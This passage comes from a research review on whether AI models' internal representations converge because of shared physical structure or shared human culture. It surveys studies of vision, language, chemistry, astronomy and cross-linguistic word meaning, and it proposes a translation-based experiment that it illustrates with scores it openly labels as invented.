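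With one candidate per category, the two models chose the same item in 23.1% of cases, but both were right in only 11.7%, so about half of their agreements were on the wrong category. In one case, both matched a bookshop with a library. Both places are full of bookshelves, so they look alike and have similar descriptions. The difference between buying a book and borrowing one is a custom, and neither model had learned it well enough to tell a bookshop from a library.

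The revised paper uses a rank correlation to compare whole lists of distances. The order of pictures within a category was very similar across language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Across all the pictures, agreement between text and images reached only 51% to 58% of the level between vision models, and lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words hardly improved it.

Shared writing habits could make language models agree with each other but not with vision models. Such agreement doesn't measure those habits, though, because it could also come from the language models all receiving the same Gemini captions, or from facts that are real but hard to see, such as a car's year of manufacture.

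Relative to agreement between vision models, agreement between text and images was not much higher for broad categories than for details within them. Within categories, it reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models. Between category averages, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The evidence that only coarse structure is shared comes mainly from the nearest-neighbour results.

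Stronger language models may not keep moving closer to vision models. Huh and colleagues found such a trend, but it disappeared when agreement was measured using each picture's ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures. It returned when the number of neighbours was raised to 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. When they measured the models' strength with benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they used two older tests of everyday language.

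### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Chemical data depend much more on physical laws and much less on what people choose to write. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some read molecules as strings of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, and others received the positions of atoms in space. The study also included protein models and three general language models.

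Edamadaka and colleagues included a test set, QM9, whose contents were shaped unusually little by human interests. Its small organic molecules come from a database that chemists built by having a computer list the structures allowed by simple chemical rules. On QM9, models that read molecules as strings agreed substantially with models that received atomic positions. The researchers report that the agreement scores exceeded the highest known for language and vision models.

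They also explain why this was relatively easy. Each string describes which atoms are bonded to which, and QM9's molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string contains most of what distinguishes one molecule from another. Strings and positions are therefore much closer to the one-to-one mapping in Huh and colleagues' proof than captions and photographs are.

Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed even more, with a score nearly twice the best small-molecule score. An amino-acid sequence largely determines how a protein folds, so a common physical source would produce this agreement. But ESM3 and ProstT5 learned from both sequences and structures, and the list counts each model twice, once for each kind of input. Some of the agreement could come from that joint training.

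### Shared databases and shared physics

Edamadaka and colleagues found that the more accurately a model of materials predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of UMA Medium, the best performer. They take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

The training data suggest another possible reason. The 59 entries include one untrained baseline, and each of the three general language models appears three times with different prompts. Another 34 entries are trained models that receive atomic positions, and most of these share a database:

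| Training data | Entries | Simulation method |
|---|---|---|
| MPtrj, in some cases with sAlex | 15 | PBE, Materials Project settings |
| OMat24, in some cases with other collections | 11 | PBE, OMat24 settings |
| OMat24, MPtrj and sAlex | 4 | PBE, OMat24 settings |
| SPICE | 3 | a hybrid functional |
| MAD and three other collections | 1 | PBEsol, a variant of PBE |

Researchers calculated the energies in these collections with density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave, rather than measuring them directly. PBE is one of several formulas for approximating the part nobody can calculate exactly, and it has known errors. Thirty of the 34 models learned from PBE calculations in OMat24, MPtrj or both, so any agreement among them could reflect PBE's errors as well as physics. This resembles the problem of shared culture, except that the common source is a formula rather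 than a group of writers.

Shared training data could also affect the test for convergence. Edamadaka and colleagues measured models' energy errors and their similarity to UMA Medium on materials from OMat24, which was part of UMA Medium's training data. A model that had also learned from OMat24 would probably predict those energies better and resemble UMA Medium more, even if accuracy did not itself cause similarity. The trend within single model families is better evidence for convergence, because larger versions trained on the same data were also more similar to UMA Medium.

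In their own results for familiar materials, models trained on the same data with different architectures were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different data. For instance, the eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than to the eSEN model trained on MPtrj.

MACE-OFF predicted the energies of QM9's molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it learned a less general solution, noting that the Orb V3 model did better on a more varied benchmark. But MACE-OFF was also the only family of atomic models in the study trained solely on SPICE's molecules and hybrid-functional energies. If shared data caused much of the agreement between models, one would expect a model trained on different data to have an unusual representation, even if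 it was accurate.

### Agreement without information

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models on OMol25, which contains much larger and more complex molecules than most of the atomic models were trained on. Nearly all the models did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The models now grouped by architecture instead of by training data.

To detect this, they used a measure called information imbalance, which tests how well closeness in one model's space predicts closeness in another's, separately in each direction. If prediction works well both ways, the two representations contain much the same information, but that information may be poor. For example, two models that represented only the number of atoms in a molecule would agree perfectly but contain almost no information about chemistry.

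For familiar materials, weak models instead differed from each other in many ways. Testing only the unfamiliar molecules could therefore have made a shared failure look like a universal representation. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models of materials are still limited by their data and design and don't yet encode truly universal structure.

### Web-trained models and galaxies

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies, a subject far removed from human customs. It used images from the James Webb Space Telescope and two ground-based surveys, along with spectra from the DESI instrument, which record how much light arrives from a galaxy at each wavelength.

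They first checked how much physical information the models' vectors contained. They used a simple linear model to predict three properties of 45,000 galaxies from the vectors: redshift, which indicates distance; total stellar mass; and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger models tended to give better predictions, with rank correlations between size and accuracy of 0.51 for Webb images and 0.59 for ground-based images.

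Models that encoded more physics also agreed more about which galaxies were close neighbours. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.72 within model families and about 0.45 across them. Agreement measured by CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of galaxies, showed no clear trend in most tests. Borrell and colleagues calibrated both measures against shuffled inputs, so the width of the vectors can't explain the difference.

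The test images contain no human customs, but most of the models were trained on data that reflected human choices. Nine of the eleven model families were trained on ordinary images, video or captioned pictures. ViT, ConvNeXt V2, I-JEPA and ViT-MAE all learned from versions of ImageNet, and LLaVA-1.5 uses an image encoder from CLIP. Of the other two families, AstroPT learned mainly from galaxy images and Specformer from spectra. Most of the agreement about galaxies is therefore between models trained on photographs of life on Earth, often the same photographs.

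That agreement partly reflects the galaxies themselves. In 21 pairs of ViT and ConvNeXt V2 models, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that predicted redshift, mass and star formation. Agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions had no such effect. AstroPT did not stand out from the general models, which suggests that a network can learn much of what it needs to describe galaxy images from ordinary photographs.

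The comparison with spectra is the most directly relevant to whether models' representations are similar because they learn about the same world. Image models that encoded more physics had representations more similar to those of Specformer, a model of spectra. Borrell and colleagues argue that this similarity must come from physical content, because images and spectra share essentially no low-level statistics.

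This goes a little too far. A galaxy's colour in an image is a rough summary of its spectrum, because the camera's filters divide up much of the same light that DESI spreads out. Agreement on colour alone could therefore produce part of the trend, though colour is still a physical fact about the galaxy. Specformer may also not be independent of images. Its developers built it for AstroCLIP, a system that matches spectra with galaxy images, and Borrell and colleagues list its training as contrastive. If Borrell and colleagues used weights from after that matching, Specformer had already learned indirectly from images.

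In the DINOv3 family, agreement rose with model size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, compared with 51 of 69 for the other families. Meta trained the smaller DINOv3 models to imitate the largest one. With increasing size, these smaller models generally became more like the largest one and less like the other families, but they predicted the physical properties equally well or better. Encoding physics evidently doesn't require the arrangement that the other models share. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of most later tests because it behaved differently, so their main trends describe the remaining families.

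Telescope data also has selection effects. All the models linked higher mass with higher redshift. Borrell and colleagues note that this is partly because distant galaxies are faint, so a survey detects only the brightest, which tend to be the most massive. Models can therefore agree about a pattern that comes more from the survey than from the universe, even when no human custom is involved.

### Animal brains

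Similarities between networks and animal brains are harder to attribute to training text than similarities with human brains, because humans wrote the text and other animals have never read it. The best-supported similarity between animals and networks is in how they detect simple edges. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program reconstruct patches of landscape photographs from as few components as possible. The components it learned were short bars of light and dark at different angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to. Many vision networks learn similar detectors in their first layers.

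The evidence is weaker for whole objects. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in macaques. But they fitted a separate linear map for each neuron, so the networks and the brains could be compatible without arranging information in the same way. Many of their test pictures also showed human-made objects such as cars, boats and chairs. Macaques have eyes much like ours because we share ancestors with them. Octopuses would be a more demanding test because their eyes evolved separately.

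### Concepts that no instrument measures

Agreement about edges, molecules and galaxies does not by itself make agreement about fairness or kinship likely. A redshift is the same whoever measures it, and astronomers can use telescope observations to correct a model that gets it wrong. A camera can record that one child got two slices of cake and another got one, but not whether that was fair, which may depend on their ages, who baked the cake and what the family agreed beforehand.

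Kinship is only partly physical. A DNA test can show that two people share a grandmother, but not whether they count as close family, whether they may marry or whether an adopted cousin belongs to the same group. Huh and colleagues raise a similar problem when they ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They accept that two models can't reach the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information.

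Social life may still have some structure common to all societies. Any group that hunts together has to divide the meat, and some divisions will make people stop cooperating. If that pressure leads many societies to similar ideas of fairness, models could converge on part of the concept without copying it from the same writers. The physical studies can't test this. Testing it would require models trained on the writing of peoples who had little contact with each other and divided their food by different rules, and no instrument reading could settle which model was right.

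## How much concepts differ among human languages

Linguists and psychologists have measured which concepts speakers of different languages share, and their results help predict where models should agree. If models learn what people have in common, a Hindi model and a German model should agree more closely on concepts that Hindi and German speakers share than on other concepts. Strong agreement on a concept that the speakers treat differently would suggest a common source in the training text, such as translations from English.

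Universalists hold that words mostly label concepts people already have, because all humans have similar brains and live in much the same world. Relativists hold that a vocabulary is a set of categories that developed with a culture, and that children learn the categories by learning the words. Both expect some languages to lack words such as "fjord" or "sabbath", but they disagree about everyday words such as "river" and "sad" (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020, *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*). Universalists expect the meanings of these everyday words to match closely across languages, with only random differences. Relativists expect the meanings to differ more between peoples who share less history, territory and culture.

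### One word for two concepts

In Lakhota, a Native American language, the word "wí" means both sun and moon. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (2016), Youn, Sutton and colleagues used such double meanings to measure how closely concepts are related. They looked up 22 basic concepts, such as sun, stone and lake, in printed dictionaries of 81 languages and translated the words they found back. Whenever one word covered two concepts, they linked the two.

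The links formed three clusters, one for water, one for stone and mountains, and one that mixed earth, sky and units of time. Youn and colleagues then grouped the languages by region, climate, coastal or inland location, and whether they had a literary tradition. The groups' networks were far more alike than networks with the concepts shuffled. With rare exceptions, they also differed from each other no more than networks from same-sized groups of randomly chosen languages.

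Youn and colleagues chose languages from many families and regions, which reduces Galton's problem. But some groups were small, with 29 languages for the Americas and 20 for Eurasia, so the study could have missed moderate effects of culture or environment. They acknowledge that they can show only that any such effects are too weak for their data to detect. They also left out body parts, social relations and abstract ideas.

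The larger limitation for language models is that a dictionary lists what a word can mean but not how often people use it in each sense. Models learn from how often words occur together, so two languages that combine the same meanings in one word could still lead to different representations.

### Emotion words

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, applied a similar method to 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families. It found considerable variation. Austronesian languages tended to link surprise with fear, for example, while Tai-Kadai languages tended to link it with hope. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant and how physically arousing they were.

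Comparing whole language families keeps closely related languages from counting as separate cases. It doesn't remove the effect of contact between families, and families whose languages are spoken near each other had more similar emotion words.

*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) describes work from the 1970s suggesting that, in many language communities, a word's emotional associations vary along the same three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. A Persian model and an English one would therefore probably both represent grief as unpleasant, but one might place it closer to regret and the other closer to anxiety.

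Translated sentences are a poor test of such differences. *CULEMO* (2025), a paper on how models understand emotion across cultures, reports that Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness" and Amharic has no exact term for "surprise". It also cites a 2023 study in which roughly half of machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion adequately.

### How people use everyday words

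Thompson and colleagues studied usage instead of dictionary meanings. They compared 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, using word vectors trained on each language's edition of Wikipedia. For a concept $c$ in language $i$, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, $N_i(c)$, and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the translation of $c$ in language $j$:

$$a_{i\to j}(c) = \operatorname*{corr}_{w\in N_i(c)}\bigl(s_i(c,w),\ s_j(c',w')\bigr)$$

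Here $s$ is the similarity of two words' vectors, and $c'$ and $w'$ are translations. They averaged the results in both directions.

For example, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" in English include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French equivalents have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". For these three words alone, the correlation between the English and French similarities would be only 0.16. But the French word used for "delicate" here is "fin", which also means "end", so its low similarity may have little to do with ideas of beauty.

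| Words | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

As a benchmark, two sets of English vectors trained on different text had an average alignment of 0.53. Scores for individual words ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty", so some words score low because the method measures them badly. The low score for "feather" therefore isn't enough to show that people think about feathers differently.

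The highest scores don't necessarily reflect the structure of the world either. Counting in tens and dividing the year into twelve months are human inventions that many societies now share. Munduruku, a language spoken in Brazil, traditionally had number words only up to about five. Models of Spanish and Russian could match almost perfectly on "thirty" because speakers of both languages adopted the same counting system.

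Thompson and colleagues' better evidence for cultural influence is that alignment was higher between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, judged by 92 non-linguistic traits such as how they obtain food. This remained true after the researchers controlled for geographic distance and the languages' history, although they had detailed family trees only for Indo-European languages. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment.

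The link with culture was strongest for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), time (0.27), animals (0.26) and the body (0.23). It was weakest, and not statistically significant, for motion, basic actions, emotion and thought. The result for the body matters for Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with bilingual models because the physical terms they used as a control included words for body parts, which culture evidently influences. The result for emotion doesn't contradict Jackson and colleagues' findings, since emotion words can vary without following a general measure of cultural similarity.

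When Thompson and colleagues measured alignment by double meanings instead of usage, the link with cultural similarity disappeared, as in Youn and colleagues' study. The usage measure matched human judgements of Dutch and English translations much better than the double-meaning measure. Both kinds of study may be right, because languages may extend words to new meanings in similar ways but use the resulting words differently.

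### Close neighbours and distant topics

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, trained separate word vectors for 35 languages on Wikipedia. They also trained vectors on 38,500 English essays by native speakers of the same 35 languages. The essays came from the TOEFL English test and answered a common set of 28 questions. Unlike the Wikipedia articles, they can be compared without translation and cover the same topics for every group.

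In both the essays and Wikipedia, distances between words within a cluster, such as foods or religious words, were more similar across languages than distances between clusters. Two languages might both group "bread" with "rice" but differ in how close food words are to religious words. The correlation between languages was slightly higher within clusters than between them, by an average of 0.058 for the essays and 0.038 for Wikipedia, and this difference grew when the researchers divided the words into more clusters.

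If the world produces local groupings and culture influences the links between distant topics, then agreement between models about those links would be a better sign of shared cultural input than agreement about local groupings. There would be little reason to suspect a common source if two models both placed "dog" near "wolf", but more reason if both linked family with mountains and injustice.

Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words varied less than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship with concreteness. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger sample of 10,000 words and to comparing all pairs, not just close neighbours. However, they write that their repeat of the earlier analysis showed a "small negative relationship" between concreteness and alignment. Read literally, this is the opposite of their main result,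 so the question is less settled than either paper suggests.

In a study that tested Youn and colleagues' 22 natural concepts, languages spoken closer together used the words for 20 of them in more similar ways. Differences in physical environment predicted variation for only six. The study's analysis of a wider vocabulary included geography, environment, grammar, word forms and culture together, but these factors overlap, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of contact between languages from those of common descent.

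### Senses, climate and the choice of comparison

Word meanings also look more or less universal depending on which words researchers measure them against. Fu, Chu and colleagues compared word vectors from 53 languages in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026). When they described each concept by its closeness to words for 13 dimensions with known links to brain activity, such as colour, taste, number and emotion, the average correlation between languages was about 0.56. When they used closeness to every word in the list instead, it was about 0.40. Groups of random words seldom produced correlations as high as the 13 dimensions did.

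Fu and colleagues also found that climate helped explain the remaining differences after they accounted for geographic, linguistic and cultural distance. Ratings by 253 speakers of eight languages gave similar evidence. The study is correlational, but it suggests that some disagreement between models could come from climate rather than culture.

These results aren't a fully independent standard for language models, because Thompson, Lewis, Fu and their colleagues all used word vectors, which also come from text. Overlap between Wikipedia's editions can make languages look more alike than their speakers' concepts are. Thompson and colleagues got similar results from film subtitles, but many subtitles are translations of English-language films. The dictionary studies, the TOEFL essays, the ratings and colour-naming experiments provide a partial check.

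### Colour naming

Colour is the best-studied case because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared how speakers of 20 languages named colour chips. They concluded that languages draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories and add them in a largely fixed order. Universalists saw this as strong support for their view. But most of the speakers lived in the San Francisco area and also spoke English, which could have influenced their answers.

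Relativists found evidence in languages such as Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea. Berinmo uses "nol" for most greens and blues, and "wor" for yellows and some greens. In experiments, its speakers distinguished colours more easily across the boundary between "nol" and "wor" than across the English boundary between green and blue. English speakers showed the reverse pattern.

The World Color Survey reduced the problem of contact with English by collecting colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, though many of the languages come from the same few regions. Kay and Terry Regier found that the centres of colour categories clustered in similar places across these languages. Regier and colleagues later used a computer to shift each language's categories around the hue circle. In most languages, the real categories grouped similar colours better than the shifted ones.

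Many researchers now accept that human vision makes some ways of dividing colours more useful than others, but that a community's needs and history influence how many colour words it has and where their boundaries fall. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for dark blue ("siniy") and light blue ("goluboy"). Separate models trained on English and Russian should therefore both place orange between red and yellow, but they could reasonably differ in whether they group light and dark blue into one category.

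### What models produce in different languages

Models sometimes reproduce such differences in their answers. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name colours in English and Russian, and its answers reflected known differences between speakers of the two languages. This is a relatively easy test, because Russian text uses different words for light and dark blue.

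In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept images and text. Across nine languages, they found severe imbalances that favoured English and Chinese, which they attribute to the training data.

In their main English experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed six models 957 plain colours and collected 100 answers from each model for every colour. Twenty-one colour terms common to the models made up 67.7% of all answers. The researchers suggest that these terms represent perceptual categories that emerge naturally from training on images and text. But the models all learned from human descriptions and answered in English, so they could also have picked up the same English colour vocabulary. On 111 highly typical colours, the models matched human names 83% to 100% of the time. On a wider set of 330, they matched two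 computer models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. People agree most on typical colours, so testing only those would exaggerate how well models reproduce human categories.

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023), Shreya Havaldar and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers reflected predominantly Western emotional norms, even when the prompts were in other languages. The study tested early systems, and newer ones may do better when a prompt makes the cultural setting clear.

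In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), Tarek Naous and colleagues had models complete Arabic sentences. The models often favoured Western names, foods and drinks where Arab ones would have been more suitable. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) discusses two ways a multilingual model could end up with the same associations in every language. English could dominate because it supplies most of the training data, or associations could pass easily between all the languages.

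The bias also appeared in models trained only on Arabic, which neither explanation accounts for. The same paper reports a suggested cause, a strong Western bias in the sources of training text, whatever their language. If so, a model trained on one language can still learn much of another culture's outlook. Agreement between an Arabic and an English model would then be weaker evidence of universal concepts than the difference in language suggests.

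### Differences inside the models

A model's answers are indirect evidence about its representations, because it can know that Russians distinguish two blues and answer accordingly without arranging colours differently inside. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore examined the vectors in six models, five trained on text alone and one on text and images. They gave the models people's descriptions of colours in up to ten languages and used CKA to compare how each layer arranged the colours.

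Agreement between languages ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7. It was highest in the early layers and fell towards the output. Agreement with CIELAB, the colour space based on human vision, was only about 0 to 0.2. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a partly universal structure for colour language, but not for colour perception.

The descriptions may explain some of the weak match with vision. One of the two collections includes French names such as "petite amie" (girlfriend), which tell a reader almost nothing about the colour. Huh and colleagues found a closer resemblance to CIELAB when they used ordinary colour words. The agreement between languages is also hard to interpret, because each model uses the same parameters for all its languages. Borrowed words, such as "navy" in the Portuguese descriptions, could account for some of the agreement in early layers.

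Multilingual models tend to separate their languages before producing output, so the fall in later layers doesn't show that the models have learned real differences between speakers. To test for that, researchers would need to check whether the models represent colours differently in Russian and English in the same places that Russian and English speakers differ.

Evidence from inside models is also mixed for emotion. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which neurons that responded to emotion in one language often failed to do so in others. It also notes disagreement over whether changing the same internal activity can influence a model's behaviour in several languages. Neurons that respond in only one language may be responding to its vocabulary rather than to a different concept of emotion. Havaldar and colleagues found that emotion vectors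 in a multilingual model were centred on English. This could be true even if each language used different neurons. For example, a model could process Japanese and English words for shame separately and still give both the associations that "shame" has for Americans.

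## A study design that would separate world structure from shared culture

A model trained only on Arabic can still learn Western associations, so comparing models trained on different languages doesn't cleanly separate language from culture. Researchers could separate them by independently varying the language of the training text and the culture of its writers. The study below is a proposal for doing this. Nobody appears to have run it, and its scores are invented.

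### Four kinds of training text

With Chinese and English, machine translation makes four combinations possible:

| | Chinese authors | English-speaking authors |
|---|---|---|
| Text in Chinese | original Chinese | translated from English |
| Text in English | translated from Chinese | original English |

Each model would train on only one kind of text. Comparing a model trained on text originally written in English with one trained on English translations of Chinese text would change the writers' culture while keeping the language the same. To change the language but not the culture, the study would compare the first model with one trained on Chinese translations of English text. Zhou and colleagues changed both at once by comparing monolingual models trained on original English and original Chinese.

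The design only works if translated text keeps its authors' outlook. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it does in *MultiSynt/MT*, a collection of English web pages machine-translated into 36 languages. They trained four Norwegian models with the same architecture, two on Norwegian web pages and two on translated English ones. Throughout training, the models trained on Norwegian pages were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster. The models trained on translated pages eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two English-language tests of common sense and science. Each model was trained only once, and the English pages came from a more strictly filtered collection than the Norwegian ones. But better source text would not explain why the models trained on translations did worse on idioms.

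### What to hold constant

Researchers would need to divide up the documents before translating any of them. Otherwise, the same page could appear in the English corpus and, in translation, in the Chinese one, and models trained on the two would share a document. Researchers would then train five models on each kind of text, giving each model its own documents and random starting weights. Comparing models trained on the same kind of text would show how well two models agree when they differ only in their documents and starting weights.

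All models would have the same architecture and number of training steps. Their corpora would be matched for amount of content, as the Goldfish models' corpora were. The models could use a single tokenizer built from equal amounts of all four corpora. Shared tokens couldn't link the languages, because the models would share no parameters.

One translation system should handle both directions, so that its biases affect both translated corpora. Google's *TranslateGemma*, a family of open translation models, is a candidate because Google trained and tested it on 55 language pairs, including some with Chinese.

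### Controls

The study needs models trained on scrambled text as well as untrained models, because training can replace the similarity produced by architecture alone with another kind. Researchers would scramble the text by replacing each occurrence of a noun, verb or adjective with a newly drawn random word of the same class, choosing common words more often. The text would keep its grammar and word frequencies but lose nearly all information about which things go together. Two models trained on scrambled text in different languages might still have slightly similar representations, because common words usually have common translations.

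A cloned language would mainly test the measurements. A model trained only on a clone of English should match an English model as closely as a second English model does, because an untrained network has no prior associations with particular token numbers. A lower score would point to a mistake in the procedure.

Clones would be more informative if researchers compared them with other second languages in a small set of bilingual models. Each model could be trained on English plus a clone of English, Chinese translated from English, or text originally written in Chinese. If Chinese authors' associations cause the kind of shift in English concepts that Mukherjee and colleagues found, "wedding" should move towards "red" most in the models trained on original Chinese.

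### Choosing the concepts in advance

The researchers should publish their concepts before they train any models, so that they can't pick the ones that give a striking result. They would need three lists, with words of similar frequency:

- Concepts that both languages sort alike, such as stone, water and the order of hues.
- Concepts that the languages sort differently although the things themselves are the same. Chinese, for example, has separate everyday words for a father's older and younger brothers, while English calls both "uncle".
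- Customs that really do differ, such as traditional bridal dress and mourning.

The list of concepts tied to customs is a check on the study's sensitivity. If the models trained on Chinese authors don't place "wedding" closer to "red" than the other models do, the study is too weak to detect subtler differences. Disagreement about customs would not count against world structure, because the models could be accurately describing different weddings. The list of concepts that cultures sort alike should leave out numbers, which depend on shared conventions, and body parts, whose use varies with culture.

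Native speakers would write half the test sentences in Chinese and half in English, and translators would then translate each half into the other language. Researchers would report results for each half separately. Idahl and colleagues found that most standard multilingual tests, many of which are translations from English, resemble web pages translated from English more than natively written ones. They recommend using natively written tests as well.

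Researchers could use Thompson and colleagues' alignment measure, where 1 is a perfect match, as the main score, but replace each concept's nearest neighbours with a fixed list of comparison words.

### What each explanation predicts

| Result | World structure | Shared cultural input | Architecture and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing only the language | small | small | small |
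| Effect of changing only the authors, for concepts sorted alike | small | clear fall | small |
| Effect of changing only the authors, for concepts sorted differently | small | largest fall | small |
| Agreement between models of scrambled text | low | low | nearly as high as for normal text |

These predictions assume that only one explanation applies. A mixture is more likely, and the sizes of the effects would show how much each explanation contributes.

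### Working through invented scores

Suppose the study produced these average scores:

| What the two models share | Concepts sorted alike | Concepts sorted differently |
|---|---|---|
| Language and authors' culture | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Authors' culture only | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Language only | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Neither, with scrambled text | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Two comparisons show the effect of the authors, one within a language and one between languages. With $s_{LA}$ for models that share both, $s_A$ for authors only, $s_L$ for language only and $s_0$ for neither, the average effect is

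$$a = \frac{(s_{LA} - s_L) + (s_A - s_0)}{2}$$

This gives (0.10 + 0.08)/2 = 0.09 for concepts sorted alike and (0.30 + 0.28)/2 = 0.29 for concepts sorted differently. The corresponding effects of language are only 0.05 and 0.07.

Averaging the within-language and between-language comparisons also removes one distortion. Two models may be more alike because both learned from translations or both learned from originals. Pairs that share both language and authors, or neither, always match in this way, while pairs that share only one never do. If matching adds a fixed amount $t$ to the score, the within-language comparison overstates the effect of shared authors by $t$ and the between-language comparison understates it by $t$, so the errors cancel in the average.

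Because models trained on scrambled text score low, architecture can explain little of the agreement. For concepts sorted alike, models that share neither language nor authors keep 79% of the agreement above the scrambled-text level, since (0.66 − 0.12)/(0.80 − 0.12) = 0.79. For concepts sorted differently, they keep 46%. These results would mean that agreement about stone and water mostly doesn't depend on sharing a language or authors, as the world-structure explanation predicts, while more than half the agreement about uncles does.

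If the 0.66 had been 0.25, shared culture would be the better explanation even for stone and water. If the 0.42 had been 0.64, that would be strong evidence for world structure, because models would be finding much the same arrangement even where people sort things differently. If models trained on scrambled text had scored 0.60, researchers would have to attribute most of the agreement to architecture, the training objective and word frequency.

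### Counting cultures instead of sentences

The invented scores describe one pair of cultures. Adding test sentences would measure that pair more precisely but would not show whether the result holds for others. Suppose the true effect varies between pairs of cultures with a standard deviation $\tau$, and between concepts with a standard deviation $\sigma$. With $P$ independent pairs and $n$ concepts for each, the standard error of the average is

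$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Pn}}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, one pair with 1,000 concepts gives a standard error of 0.052. Testing 100,000 concepts with that one pair lowers it only to 0.050, but testing six pairs with 1,000 concepts each lowers it to 0.021.

Each pair would contribute one number to the final analysis, such as the authors' effect for concepts sorted differently minus their effect for concepts sorted alike. For Chinese and English, this difference is 0.29 − 0.09 = 0.20. If the six pairs gave 0.20, 0.14, 0.25, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.11, the average would be 0.16, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.22.

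The six pairs should involve twelve different languages. If Chinese appeared in three of them, anything unusual about the Chinese corpus would affect three results. Related languages also provide less independent evidence, because their speakers inherited or borrowed many of the same categories. By the formula for correlated models, four Romance languages with a correlation of 0.8 would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

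With five models for each kind of text, six pairs would require 120 models, which is feasible if the models are small. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports training a Chinese model with 294 million parameters in about four hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, training all 120 models would take about 20 days on a single processor. The translation and the controls would add to this.

### Traces of translation

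Even good translations differ from text originally written in the same language. Linguists call these differences translationese. They include simpler, more conventional wording and traces of the source language's grammar. According to *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), they can remain even after a person has edited a machine translation.

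Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models (125 million parameters) on English translated from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on original English. A 100 MB sample of original English contained about 836,000 different words, while translated samples of the same size contained between 351,000 and 611,000. None of the models trained on translated text predicted original English as well as the models trained on it. Models also tended to predict each other's training text better when their source languages had similar grammar, so the translated English differed depending on its source language.

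English translated from Chinese may resemble original Chinese because of leftover Chinese grammar, which would look like an effect of Chinese authors. Averaging the two comparisons would not remove this bias, because the leftover grammar lowers agreement with original English and raises agreement with original Chinese. But it should affect concepts on every list, so the difference in the effect between lists is a safer measure than the effect on any one list.

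Researchers could also translate some English pages into Chinese and back. This text would have English-speaking authors but contain many of the marks of translation from Chinese. If a model trained on it matched the Chinese models as closely as a model trained on translations of Chinese authors' work did, translationese would be the likely cause of the match.

The translation system may also add its own associations. For instance, if it translated every kind of Chinese dumpling as "ravioli", the English text would lose a distinction made in the original. Such losses would make the two groups of authors look more alike than they are. Speakers of both languages should therefore check how the system translates the chosen concepts before anyone trains a model.

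Translations hidden among the originals would have a similar effect. If a tenth of the "original" Chinese pages were translations from English, researchers would probably underestimate the authors' effect. Kunz notes that simple classifiers can reliably distinguish translated from original text and identify the source language, so researchers could use one to remove translations from the originals.

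### Topics and model size

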